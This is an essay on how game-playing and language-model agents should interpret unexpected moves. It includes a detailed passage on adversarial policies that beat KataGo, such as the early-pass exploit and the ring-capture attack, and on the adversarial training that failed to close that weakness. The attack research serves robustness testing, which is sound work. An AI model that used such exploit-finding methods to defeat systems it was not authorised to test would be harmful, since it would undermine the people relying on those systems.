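An agent that reads nothing into its partner's choices can't use the information those choices carry. In the pet game, a team with a shared code earns 10, while the off-belief team earns 5. In trampoline-tiger, Bob would leave the lever alone even after Alice jumped.

The designer can restore some inference by repeating the procedure with π₁ as the new base policy. A level-2 agent assumes past moves came from a level-1 agent, which shares useful facts and avoids bad moves. Hu and colleagues compared several levels in two-player Hanabi, pairing each agent with itself, with agents from other runs of the same method, and with a program that imitates human players.

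| Training method | With itself | With another run | With the human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (simplified action decoder) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The self-play agents used a different network, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but the drop from 23.97 to 2.52 is far too large for the network to explain. Because it had no conventions, the level-1 agent scored about three points lower when it played with itself, but by level 4 this loss had almost disappeared. More levels don't help with every partner. With an other-play agent that relied on number hints, the average score fell from 15.99 at level 2 to 14.46 at level 4.

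Higher levels also bring back the problem of tiny probabilities. A level-1 policy rarely makes moves it considers bad, so a level-2 agent has to interpret those moves from very few examples. Hu and colleagues found that even in the pet game, separate runs began to disagree at higher levels because some situations were so rare. They suggest raising the temperature, though this also leads to more mistakes.

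Even at level 1, a large game requires an approximation. Hu and colleagues used a belief network like the one in learned belief search, but trained it on games played by random players. Skilled play soon leads to histories that random players almost never produce. Bayes' rule defines a belief for each of these histories, but the network has to generalize to estimate it.

### An attack on a Go program

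Go is the cleanest test of whether training can cover enough positions, because both players see the whole board. An agent has no hidden information to form beliefs about, so if it misjudges a strange position, the error comes from its training or its search. Players take turns placing stones, try to surround territory, and capture groups of stones that they enclose.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a network trained by self-play with a search that looks ahead from the current position. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move. The researchers extended the method that Gleave and colleagues had used earlier to attack simulated robots. They trained the attacker only against frozen copies of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network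 to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker could query the network but not see the weights.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

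They trained a second attacker against this patched version, and it found a much more serious weakness. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This "cyclic" attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, which already makes KataGo much stronger than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

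Human amateurs easily beat the attacker, so it wasn't a better Go player than KataGo. Self-play hadn't prepared KataGo for these rings, much as it hadn't prepared the robot runner for a blocker that lay down.

### Defences and new attacks

KataGo's developers began adversarial training in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from cyclic positions. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

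Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two new ones. The first new defence was nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then a new attacker trained against the updated KataGo. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

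| Program under attack | KataGo-style visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, without adversarial training | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of adversarial training | 65,536 | 42% |
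| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence in the table lost often to an attacker trained against it. The attackers differ from row to row, so the table doesn't measure steady progress or decline. All six attacks in the table use rings, but another attacker found a different weakness in the December 2023 network. It got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly in a position where the rule against repeating the board then blocked the recapture. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits but did less well against deeper search.

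Coverage fell short in the nine-round experiment. At moderate search, each version of KataGo usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones, but the next attacker could win by changing the size or position of the ring, or the stones inside it. People hardly notice these differences and find the defence about equally easy in each case. KataGo had learned to handle the examples without learning the general rule behind them.

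The transformer result suggests that convolutional networks aren't the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely explanation, because an agent has little incentive to explore when its opponent reasons exactly as it does, but they don't test this against other training methods.

### Whether anyone has closed the weakness

More recent networks may resist the known attacks better. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from Wang and colleagues' attacker, this lowered their measure of the chance that an attack succeeds from 70.44% to 23.91%. Both networks had learned from human games, and the attacks came from a fixed collection. Tseng and colleagues' defences also did well against existing attacks. Training a new attacker against the new network would be a harder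 test.

The KataGo project released a transformer-based design in 2026. According to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, it analyses games more accurately and makes fewer errors in complicated fights. AI Sensei sells Go analysis, and its claim concerns ordinary games. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the top-ranked player Shin Jin-seo, given a two-stone head start, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026. He won the deciding game by playing for territory, so the match is also little evidence about rings. Without tests against a newly trained attacker, these reports don't show that the weakness has gone, and the 2024 failures shouldn't be taken as a measurement of the 2026 program.

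### Why training can't cover everything

The number of possible opponents grows far too quickly for training to include them all. In one round of the entry example, an opponent that doesn't randomize has three possible policies. If it can respond in later rounds to the agent's earlier replies, it has 21 policies for two rounds, 903 for three, about 1.6 million for four and more than 5 trillion for five. These totals count policies that would always behave alike as one. Language-model agents face far more possibilities.

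Deployment also changes which of these opponents the agent meets. Trivedi and colleagues call an agent's strategy self-undermining if exploiting patterns in past behaviour gives others a reason to abandon those patterns. Go is a small example. People had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited its weakness with rings. After studying the attacker's games, a Go expert on their team beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. Other people then used the method against several Go programs, and positions that had been rare became common because the programs handled them badly.

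Training on a prediction of how others will adapt has several difficulties. Trivedi and colleagues argue that a widely deployed agent creates situations with no historical precedent, and that people may respond to the prediction itself. The entry example also shows that whichever of the two equilibria the designer predicts and trains for, informed opponents will make the prediction come true, so the designer can't use accuracy to choose between them.

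Trivedi and colleagues therefore propose dynamic evaluation, which tests an agent against others that adapt to it. In the entry example, r would score higher than l once the opponent had found its best response to each policy, even where l does better against a fixed set of training opponents. This brings some effects of deployment into training, but the designer must still choose how quickly the test opponents learn, what they know and how far ahead they reason.

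### Covering only the deviations that matter

Training doesn't have to include every possible opponent. It would be enough for the agent to handle the deviations that could do serious harm and generalize to the rest. A Go player can learn to protect a ring of stones without seeing every ring, and most of the trillions of plans in a repeated entry game differ in ways that don't affect the best reply.

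The Go experiments partly support this reply. A small amount of training was enough to defend against any fixed attack, and Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully. Defences also made some new attacks require more computing power, though the attacks remained feasible. One attacker used less than 5% of the computing power spent on the nine-round version of KataGo and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Another used more computing power, though still only 26% of KataGo's total, and won 42% at 65,536 visits.

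Finding attacks was the bottleneck in the nine-round experiment, where training attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues recommend faster ways to find varied attacks. They also suggest PSRO and DeepNash, a method that aims directly for an equilibrium and has worked in Stratego, but they tried neither in Go. Finally, they suggest continuing to update the agent while an attacker is still learning to beat it, so part of the defence would again take place during deployment.

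PSRO's focus on profitable deviations is well justified in theory for two-player zero-sum games, because if no opponent can earn more than its equilibrium payoff, the agent can't earn less than its own. In practice, the best response that step 4 requires can be hard to find. Years of self-play had failed to find the cyclic attack.

Outside zero-sum games, a deviation can matter to the agent even if it doesn't benefit the opponent. Playing L against an agent that answers r lowers both players' payoffs by 2. If PSRO started at (Out, r), it would not add an opponent that plays L, however accurately it computed best responses. An opponent trained elsewhere to expect l could still play L, so the designer would have to add such opponents to the training population deliberately.

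## What the choice between the views depends on

The six views disagree about the reply in the entry example. Equal trembles, off-belief learning and a commitment to deter entry all lead to r, while forward induction leads to l. The worst-case rule mixes the two, and an agent that changes its model could choose either. The best choice of view depends on what usually causes unexpected moves, how much harm a wrong reply does, and whether opponents can learn the agent's rule and exploit it.

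### Testing beliefs about moves that nobody makes

If play has settled on (Out, r), it is hard to find out what the agent believes about entrants. A researcher could offer it a choice between two bets. One pays 1 unit if the opponent plays L, and the other pays half a unit if the opponent enters at all. An agent with p above 1/2 should bet on L. But an agent that is certain of Out expects nothing from either bet, so the researcher can't infer p from its choice. The opponent's belief about the agent's reply is also hard to test, because an opponent that stays out never sees a reply, so nobody could settle a bet on l or r.

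*Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games* (Siniscalchi, 2022) solves both problems with a slightly stronger idea of rationality and a new kind of experiment. A structurally rational player treats every information set where it might move as possible, however unlikely. Formally, a perturbation of the player's beliefs is a sequence of probability distributions over the others' strategies. Each distribution gives every such information set a positive probability, and the resulting beliefs at those information sets approach the player's own along the sequence. A strategy is structurally rational if, for at least one perturbation, it maximizes the player's expected payoff, calculated before play, under every distribution in the sequence.

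Suppose the agent has p = 0.4. If the opponent enters, the half unit is worth 0.1 more than the bet on L. Any positive probability of entry, however small, therefore makes the agent strictly prefer the half unit. The definition allows any perturbation that fits the player's beliefs, so it doesn't require entry to be a mistake or a message.

The experiment has three steps:

1. Every player reports a complete strategy and chooses a side bet.
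2. The experimenter picks one player at random. That player plays the game, and the experimenter carries out the other players' reported strategies.
3. The chosen player receives one of three prizes, with equal probability: the payoff from the game, the payoff from the side bet, or a small bonus if the player's moves matched the report. The others receive a fixed amount.

The agent reports l or r even if the opponent stays out, so the experimenter can always settle the opponent's bet on the agent's reply. If the opponent reports Out, the agent's bet on L lapses, but a structurally rational agent has already chosen its bet as if it might count. Siniscalchi proves that structurally rational players' bets reveal their beliefs and that the procedure doesn't change which strategies are rational, provided players expect others' reports to match how those others would really play. Sequential rationality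 isn't enough, because it allows an agent that is sure of Out to choose either bet.

Forcing some entries would be simpler, but Siniscalchi warns that this can change the beliefs the researcher wants to measure. If the opponent can't stay out, R is no longer a foolish move, because it earns 1 against an agent that answers r, while L earns 0. An agent that knows about the forcing therefore has no reason to infer L. The experiments that forced pricing programs to cut their prices avoided this problem because the rival program saw only the new price.

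A researcher can also run a program on an input that contains an entry. The reply r suggests that p is at most 2/3, and the researcher can narrow the range by changing the payoffs. If r earns x after R instead of 2, l is better when p is above x / (1 + x). A program that answers r when x is 1 but l when x is 0.5 behaves as if p were between 1/3 and 1/2. This method could work for a language model that is given the payoffs in its instructions, but not for a network trained on only one set of payoffs.

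These methods measure an agent's beliefs but can't show whether they are correct. Checking whether 40% of entrants really play L requires observing entrants.

### How people interpret unexpected moves

Experiments with people suggest that surprising moves have several causes. *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola) used many versions of the centipede game to find out why people pass when backward induction implies they should stop. No single model explained their choices. Noisy choice, as in quantal response equilibrium, explained some people's moves. Others' moves fit level-k thinking, in which a level-0 player acts at random and a player at each higher level gives the best reply to the level below. Concern for the other player's payoff explained almost nothing.

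A pass can therefore be a slip, as the first view assumes, or a sensible move by someone with a different idea of how the other player thinks. In the second case, the surprised player needs a better model of the opponent.

In *On the beliefs off the path*, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo estimated how people's reasoning changes with experience in a game with several equilibria. Their subjects moved gradually from level 1 to level 2 and then to equilibrium play, but went back to level 1 after seeing opponents deviate from equilibrium. They seem to have responded to a surprise by doubting the opponent's reasoning rather than by looking for a hidden message. In the entry example, a level-1 agent expects L and R equally often and answers r. The estimated long-run shares of behaviour were 42.6% equilibrium, 37.9% level 2, 16.6% level 1 and 2.9% level 0.

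People sometimes read messages as forward induction recommends. Banks, Camerer and Porter (1990), in *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, designed six games, each with two equilibria, one meeting a stricter standard than the other. In one game, the sender is equally likely to be type A or type B. In the equilibrium that meets the weaker standard, both types send message y, which earns A 3 and B 2. Message x could earn B 3 but A at most 2, so only B could gain by switching to it. This equilibrium survives only if the receiver thinks x is more than twice as likely to come from A as from B.

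Across the games, subjects tended to choose the equilibrium that met the stricter standard. This held for standards up to divinity, which also compares types that could all gain. But the senders didn't seem to follow any particular decision rule, and Banks and colleagues suggest that the outcomes depend on the specific game.

Experience can also lead people away from the stricter equilibrium. Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt proposed that the way receivers form beliefs could have this effect, and confirmed it in experiments. In the beer and quiche game, for example, suppose most beer drinkers in the first few rounds happen to be weak. Receivers learn to duel anyone who drinks beer, so both types switch to quiche. Nobody drinks beer after that, so receivers never learn that a beer drinker would now probably be strong. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games*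 reports that Brandts and Holt's account correctly predicts the direction in which people switch strategies, but not how fast.

*Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets* reports a similar result. Firms knew more than investors about their own value and could spend money to signal it. The reasoning behind the intuitive criterion was often a poor predictor of play when another equilibrium was better for everyone. Investors based their bids mainly on expectations formed from the firms' earlier signals.

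*Equilibrium Selection in Sequential Games with Imperfect Information* (Eguia, Llorente-Saguer and colleagues, 2018) selects the actions that are optimal for the largest set of beliefs, without trying to explain the surprise. This rule also predicted behaviour well, doing better than the alternatives in an experiment on contracts between firms in a supply chain. Applied to the agent's reply to entry, it favours r, which is optimal for two thirds of the possible values of p. The rule can forecast what people do, but the fact that r is optimal for more values of p is not evidence that p has one of those values.

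For an agent that deals with people, this evidence supports starting from records of what similar people meant by similar moves. If it has no records, forward induction seems reasonable when the incentives are as clear as in the game with types A and B. The equilibrium alone is a poor guide, because many people don't follow it.

### How language models interpret them

Language models often make off-equilibrium moves. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that agents bargaining over supply contracts recognized the structure of the problem but relied on general rules of thumb, rather than the specific response to each development that equilibrium play would require. They also took more rounds to agree than they would in equilibrium. An opponent that expected equilibrium play might mistake a habitual extra round of haggling for a signal.

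In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side wanted. The agents modelled those preferences accurately but did not reliably get better deals, and the final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. An odd offer from such an agent is therefore weak evidence of a plan, even if the agent understands its opponent well.

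*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) examined how a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model identifies its opponent. The model played 250 30-round games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and saw only the last ten rounds. Its opponents always cooperated, always defected, chose at random, or followed tit for tat or grim trigger. Das and Dube cut off the model's written reasoning after each sentence, asked which strategy the opponent was using, and recorded the probability of each answer.

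Against tit for tat, the model ended almost half of the rounds with the wrong answer. In 94.6% of those rounds, it had reached the right answer earlier in the same chain of reasoning. As mutual defections built up, it increasingly mistook tit for tat for an opponent that always defects. This confusion is only partly a reasoning error, because the two strategies look the same after ten rounds of mutual defection. By defecting, the model had removed the evidence that could have corrected it, much as an agent that answers r never meets the entrants that would test its belief.

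Misidentifying the opponent didn't always matter. Against the random player, the model identified the strategy only 26% of the time, but its average probability of choosing the best action was 0.87. Defecting is the best response to a random player, and the model tended to defect when it was unsure.

Other studies test particular causes of surprise. In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025), a Mixtral model played against an opponent that defected at random. If the opponent defected early, the model defected more often for the rest of the game. The opponent's defections were independent of each other, but the model behaved as if the first few revealed a hostile opponent.

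Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, changed the opponent's strategy mid-game, which made the agent's earlier model of the opponent wrong. In their results table, the language model adapted in 3.7 rounds on average, compared with 5.4 for people. But they write in the introduction that the models adapted more slowly than people, and only ten people took part, so the experiment is weak evidence about which adapts faster.

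In Kang's simulations, copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played each other for 200 rounds, and Kang measured how often their play in rounds 161 to 180 matched an equilibrium. Models that first predicted the other player's move matched an equilibrium every time in all five games, while models that chose directly never did in two of them. This is good evidence that a simple prompt can improve ordinary play, but the simulations had no forced deviations, so the results don't show how the models would respond to an unexpected move.

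None of these studies distinguishes a mistake from a message or a faulty model, and studies that do are hard to find. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) includes a kind of noise that would be useful in such a study. Language models wrote strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, and in some matches the program flipped each player's chosen move 10% of the time. These flips are true trembles because neither player intended them.

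An experiment could show an agent the same unexpected offer after the same history and vary only the information it gets about the cause. In one version, the agent would be told that the system corrupts one message in ten. In another, it would observe that the sender gave up something valuable to make the offer. In a third, it would be told that a different program had replaced the sender. If its replies over the next few rounds were the same in all three versions, the agent would not be distinguishing between the causes.

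### What a wrong reply costs

Uncertainty about the cause matters only as much as the mistakes it leads to. The table gives the loss in the entry example relative to the best reply to the opponent's actual move.

| Agent's reply | Loss after L | Loss after R | Average loss if p = 1/2 | Average loss if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always l | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Always r | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| l with probability 2/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
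| l with probability 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Answering l with probability 2/3 guarantees the highest minimum payoff, but it can lose 4/3 compared with the best reply. The minimax regret rule instead minimizes the largest possible loss. If the agent answers l with probability q, it loses 1 − q after L and 2q after R. These are equal at q = 1/3, where the agent loses 2/3 whichever move the opponent made. This mixture also discourages entry, because an opponent that knows the agent will use it expects 1 from either L or R, compared with 2 from Out.

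An agent with a reasonable estimate of p does better with a plain reply, and the estimate doesn't have to be precise. Choosing the worse of l and r lowers the agent's payoff by |3p − 2|. If the true value of p is 0.7 and the agent answers r, it loses only 0.1, so the 100 visits that could only roughly separate 0.6 from 0.7 are nearly enough. A large error can do much more damage, since the loss is 1 if every entrant plays L and 2 if every entrant plays R.

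The cautious rules respond very differently when the stakes rise.

| Payoffs after R, from l and from r | l is better if p is above | Probability of l, best worst case | Probability of l, minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0 and 10 | 10/11 | 10/11 | 1/11 |
| −8 and 2 | 10/11 | 2/11 | 1/11 |

In both of the last two rows, answering l after R is 10 units worse than answering r. Minimax regret treats the two rows alike because it uses only the differences in payoff between replies, whereas the worst-case rule uses the payoffs themselves. When r could earn 10, the worst-case rule plays l about 91% of the time, because a large payoff after R does not improve the result after L. When l could lose 8, it plays l only 18% of the time. The worst-case rule therefore suits an agent that must avoid a disaster, such as bankruptcy, but can be a poor choice when the main risk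 is missing a large gain.

A well-known weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option the agent won't use can change its choice. Suppose an agent that can't randomize chooses r, whose largest loss is 1, over l, whose largest loss is 2. Suppose it then gets a third reply that earns 3 after L and −5 after R. The best possible result after L is now 3, so r can lose 3 while l can still lose only 2. The agent switches to l, although it would never choose the new reply, which can lose 7. A designer who uses this rule should therefore decide carefully which replies to include.

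### Opponents that learn the rule

If opponents can learn how the agent treats surprises, some of them will create surprises on purpose. For each view, the next table describes an opponent, or in one case a third party, that profits from the view's rule. The first and fifth rows use the earlier prisoner's dilemma and compare the result with mutual cooperation, which earns each player 3. The other rows use the entry example and compare the result with the opponent staying out.

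| Agent's rule | Who profits | Their gain | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every defection as a mistake and keep cooperating | An opponent that always defects | 1 per round | 3 per round |
| Read entry as L and answer l | An opponent that enters through L | 1 per round | 1 per round |
| Answer l after three entries in a row | An opponent that pretends to be an outsider | 91 in 100 rounds | 103 in 100 rounds |
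| Answer l with probability 2/3 | An opponent that plays L and would earn only 1.5 from Out | 0.5 per round | 4/3 per round |
| Punish one defection forever | A rival of both players that fakes a defection | Whatever the conflict is worth to it | 2 per round |
| Keep a policy trained mostly against entrants that play L | An opponent that learns the agent answers l | 1 per round | 1 per round |

An agent that forgives mistakes can easily limit some of these losses by counting the defections it forgives. If genuine mistakes happen in 1% of rounds, an opponent that also defects on purpose once every 100 rounds gains only 0.01 per round, and the agent loses 0.03. Over 1,000 rounds, the agent would see about 20 defections instead of 10, which is usually enough to notice.

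Waiting is less effective against a player who pretends to be an outsider. Each entry the agent waits for adds three rounds to the time the pretender needs to break even. So the agent would have to wait for 34 entries to make pretending unprofitable over 100 rounds, and it would earn nothing from a genuine outsider during those entries.

The opponent can also lose a lot of payoff while learning the rule. Suppose it wants to know whether the agent answers l with probability 0.65 or 0.70, because entering through L is profitable only in the second case. It would need to see roughly 350 replies. Each time it enters through R, it gets 1 less than it would by staying out. Entering through L would then gain it only 0.1 per round, so it would need about 3,500 more rounds to make up the loss. But this loss doesn't protect the agent if the opponent can run a copy of the agent's program without losing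 payoff, or if many opponents share what they have seen.

Opponents can also look for situations that training left out, as the attackers of KataGo did. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trains language models on games with only two legal actions, though the models can output almost any word. An agent is penalized for an illegal output. If only its opponent produces one, the training program discards the round. This keeps the training data clean, but the agent never learns how to respond when its opponent breaks the format.

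A known rule also changes the meaning of ordinary moves. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) discusses this point, the Stiglitz critique, in detail. Suppose a buyer believes a supplier's claim of a shortage only if the supplier gives something up to prove it. The buyer should then conclude that a supplier offering no such proof probably has no shortage.

The best way to find out how much a particular agent could lose is to train an attacker against it, as in the Go experiments, and use the attacker's own payoff as the reward. If the attacker earns clearly more than it would by behaving as expected, the agent's rule is exploitable. Otherwise, the rule may still have a weakness that the attacker missed.

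### Teams, rivals and mixed motives

An agent's best reply can depend on how the players' interests are related, even when its belief is the same. In the entry example, with the moves unchanged, the best reply could differ depending on whether the agent wants to maximize the two players' total payoff, its own payoff, or the opponent's loss.

| Agent's goal | Loss from r after L | Loss from l after R | When l is better |
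|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total payoff | 4 | 2 | p above 1/3 |
| Its own highest payoff | 1 | 2 | p above 2/3 |
| Lowest payoff for the opponent | 0 | 0 | Never |

With p = 1/2, a team player answers l and a self-interested agent answers r. An agent that wants to minimize the opponent's payoff can answer r without forming any belief, because r limits the opponent to 0 after L and doesn't affect the opponent's payoff after R.

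In a team, partners have no reason to exploit the agent's rule, so the agent can look for messages in unexpected moves. The main risk is that the partners learned different conventions, as the separately trained Hanabi agents did. The choice therefore depends mostly on whether the partner shares the agent's blueprint. If it probably doesn't, a policy that infers less from moves is safer.

In two-player zero-sum games, a worst-case reply limits the damage whatever caused the surprise, so the agent often doesn't need to identify the cause. A designer with good records of opponents' errors may still want to take some risk to exploit them.

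Most markets and negotiations involve mixed motives. The agent can gain from understanding a genuine message, but the opponent may have a reason to fake one. A threat can prevent a bad outcome, but carrying it out hurts both sides. The designer therefore can't choose a rule from the payoffs alone. The choice also depends on how many opponents are informed, how many are outsiders and how often each kind makes mistakes.

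### Combining the views

Some of the views answer different parts of the problem, so an agent can use several together. Milchtaich suggests one way to combine forward induction with his requirement that a reply be optimal under every remaining explanation. He gives explanations in which nobody chooses a strictly dominated action priority over those in which somebody does. An action is strictly dominated if some alternative is better whatever the others do. In the entry example, Out strictly dominates R but not L, so only L remains and the agent answers l.

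If the opponent earned 4 from Out, both L and R would be dominated. The filter would remove neither explanation, and the agent could fall back on minimax regret. With this combination, the agent uses the opponent's incentives when they are informative and otherwise avoids inventing a belief. But like forward induction alone, it requires knowing the opponent's payoffs.

An agent that isn't sure of its opponent's rationality could instead combine a test of its model with a cautious reply and a limit fixed in advance:

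1. Keep testing whether the opponent's moves fit the current model.
2. If the test rejects the model, answer entries with l one third of the time, which limits the average loss to 2/3 per entry.
3. Record whether the entrants play L or R. If nearly all play L, gradually raise the probability of l, but never above 0.65. If fewer than two thirds play L, lower it towards 0.

Under this rule, the opponent never gains by pretending to be an outsider, because it gets at most 1.95 on average from L and 2 from Out. Against a genuine outsider, the agent eventually gets 0.65 per round, as with the partial commitment in the fifth view. The limit must be lower if L might give the opponent more than 3.

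Broader training is compatible with any of these rules, because it can teach the agent to follow the rule in situations that ordinary play rarely reaches. A designer could test the trained agent on simulated entries by both routes, including some by pretenders, and check that its replies stay within the limit.

Other combinations fail because the views require incompatible responses at the same moment. An agent can't keep a reputation for always answering r and also answer l whenever it infers L. Nor can it dismiss a surprising price cut as an error and also discard its estimate of the rival's costs because of that cut. It can postpone the choice about the price cut until it has another observation, but a game with a single entry provides none.
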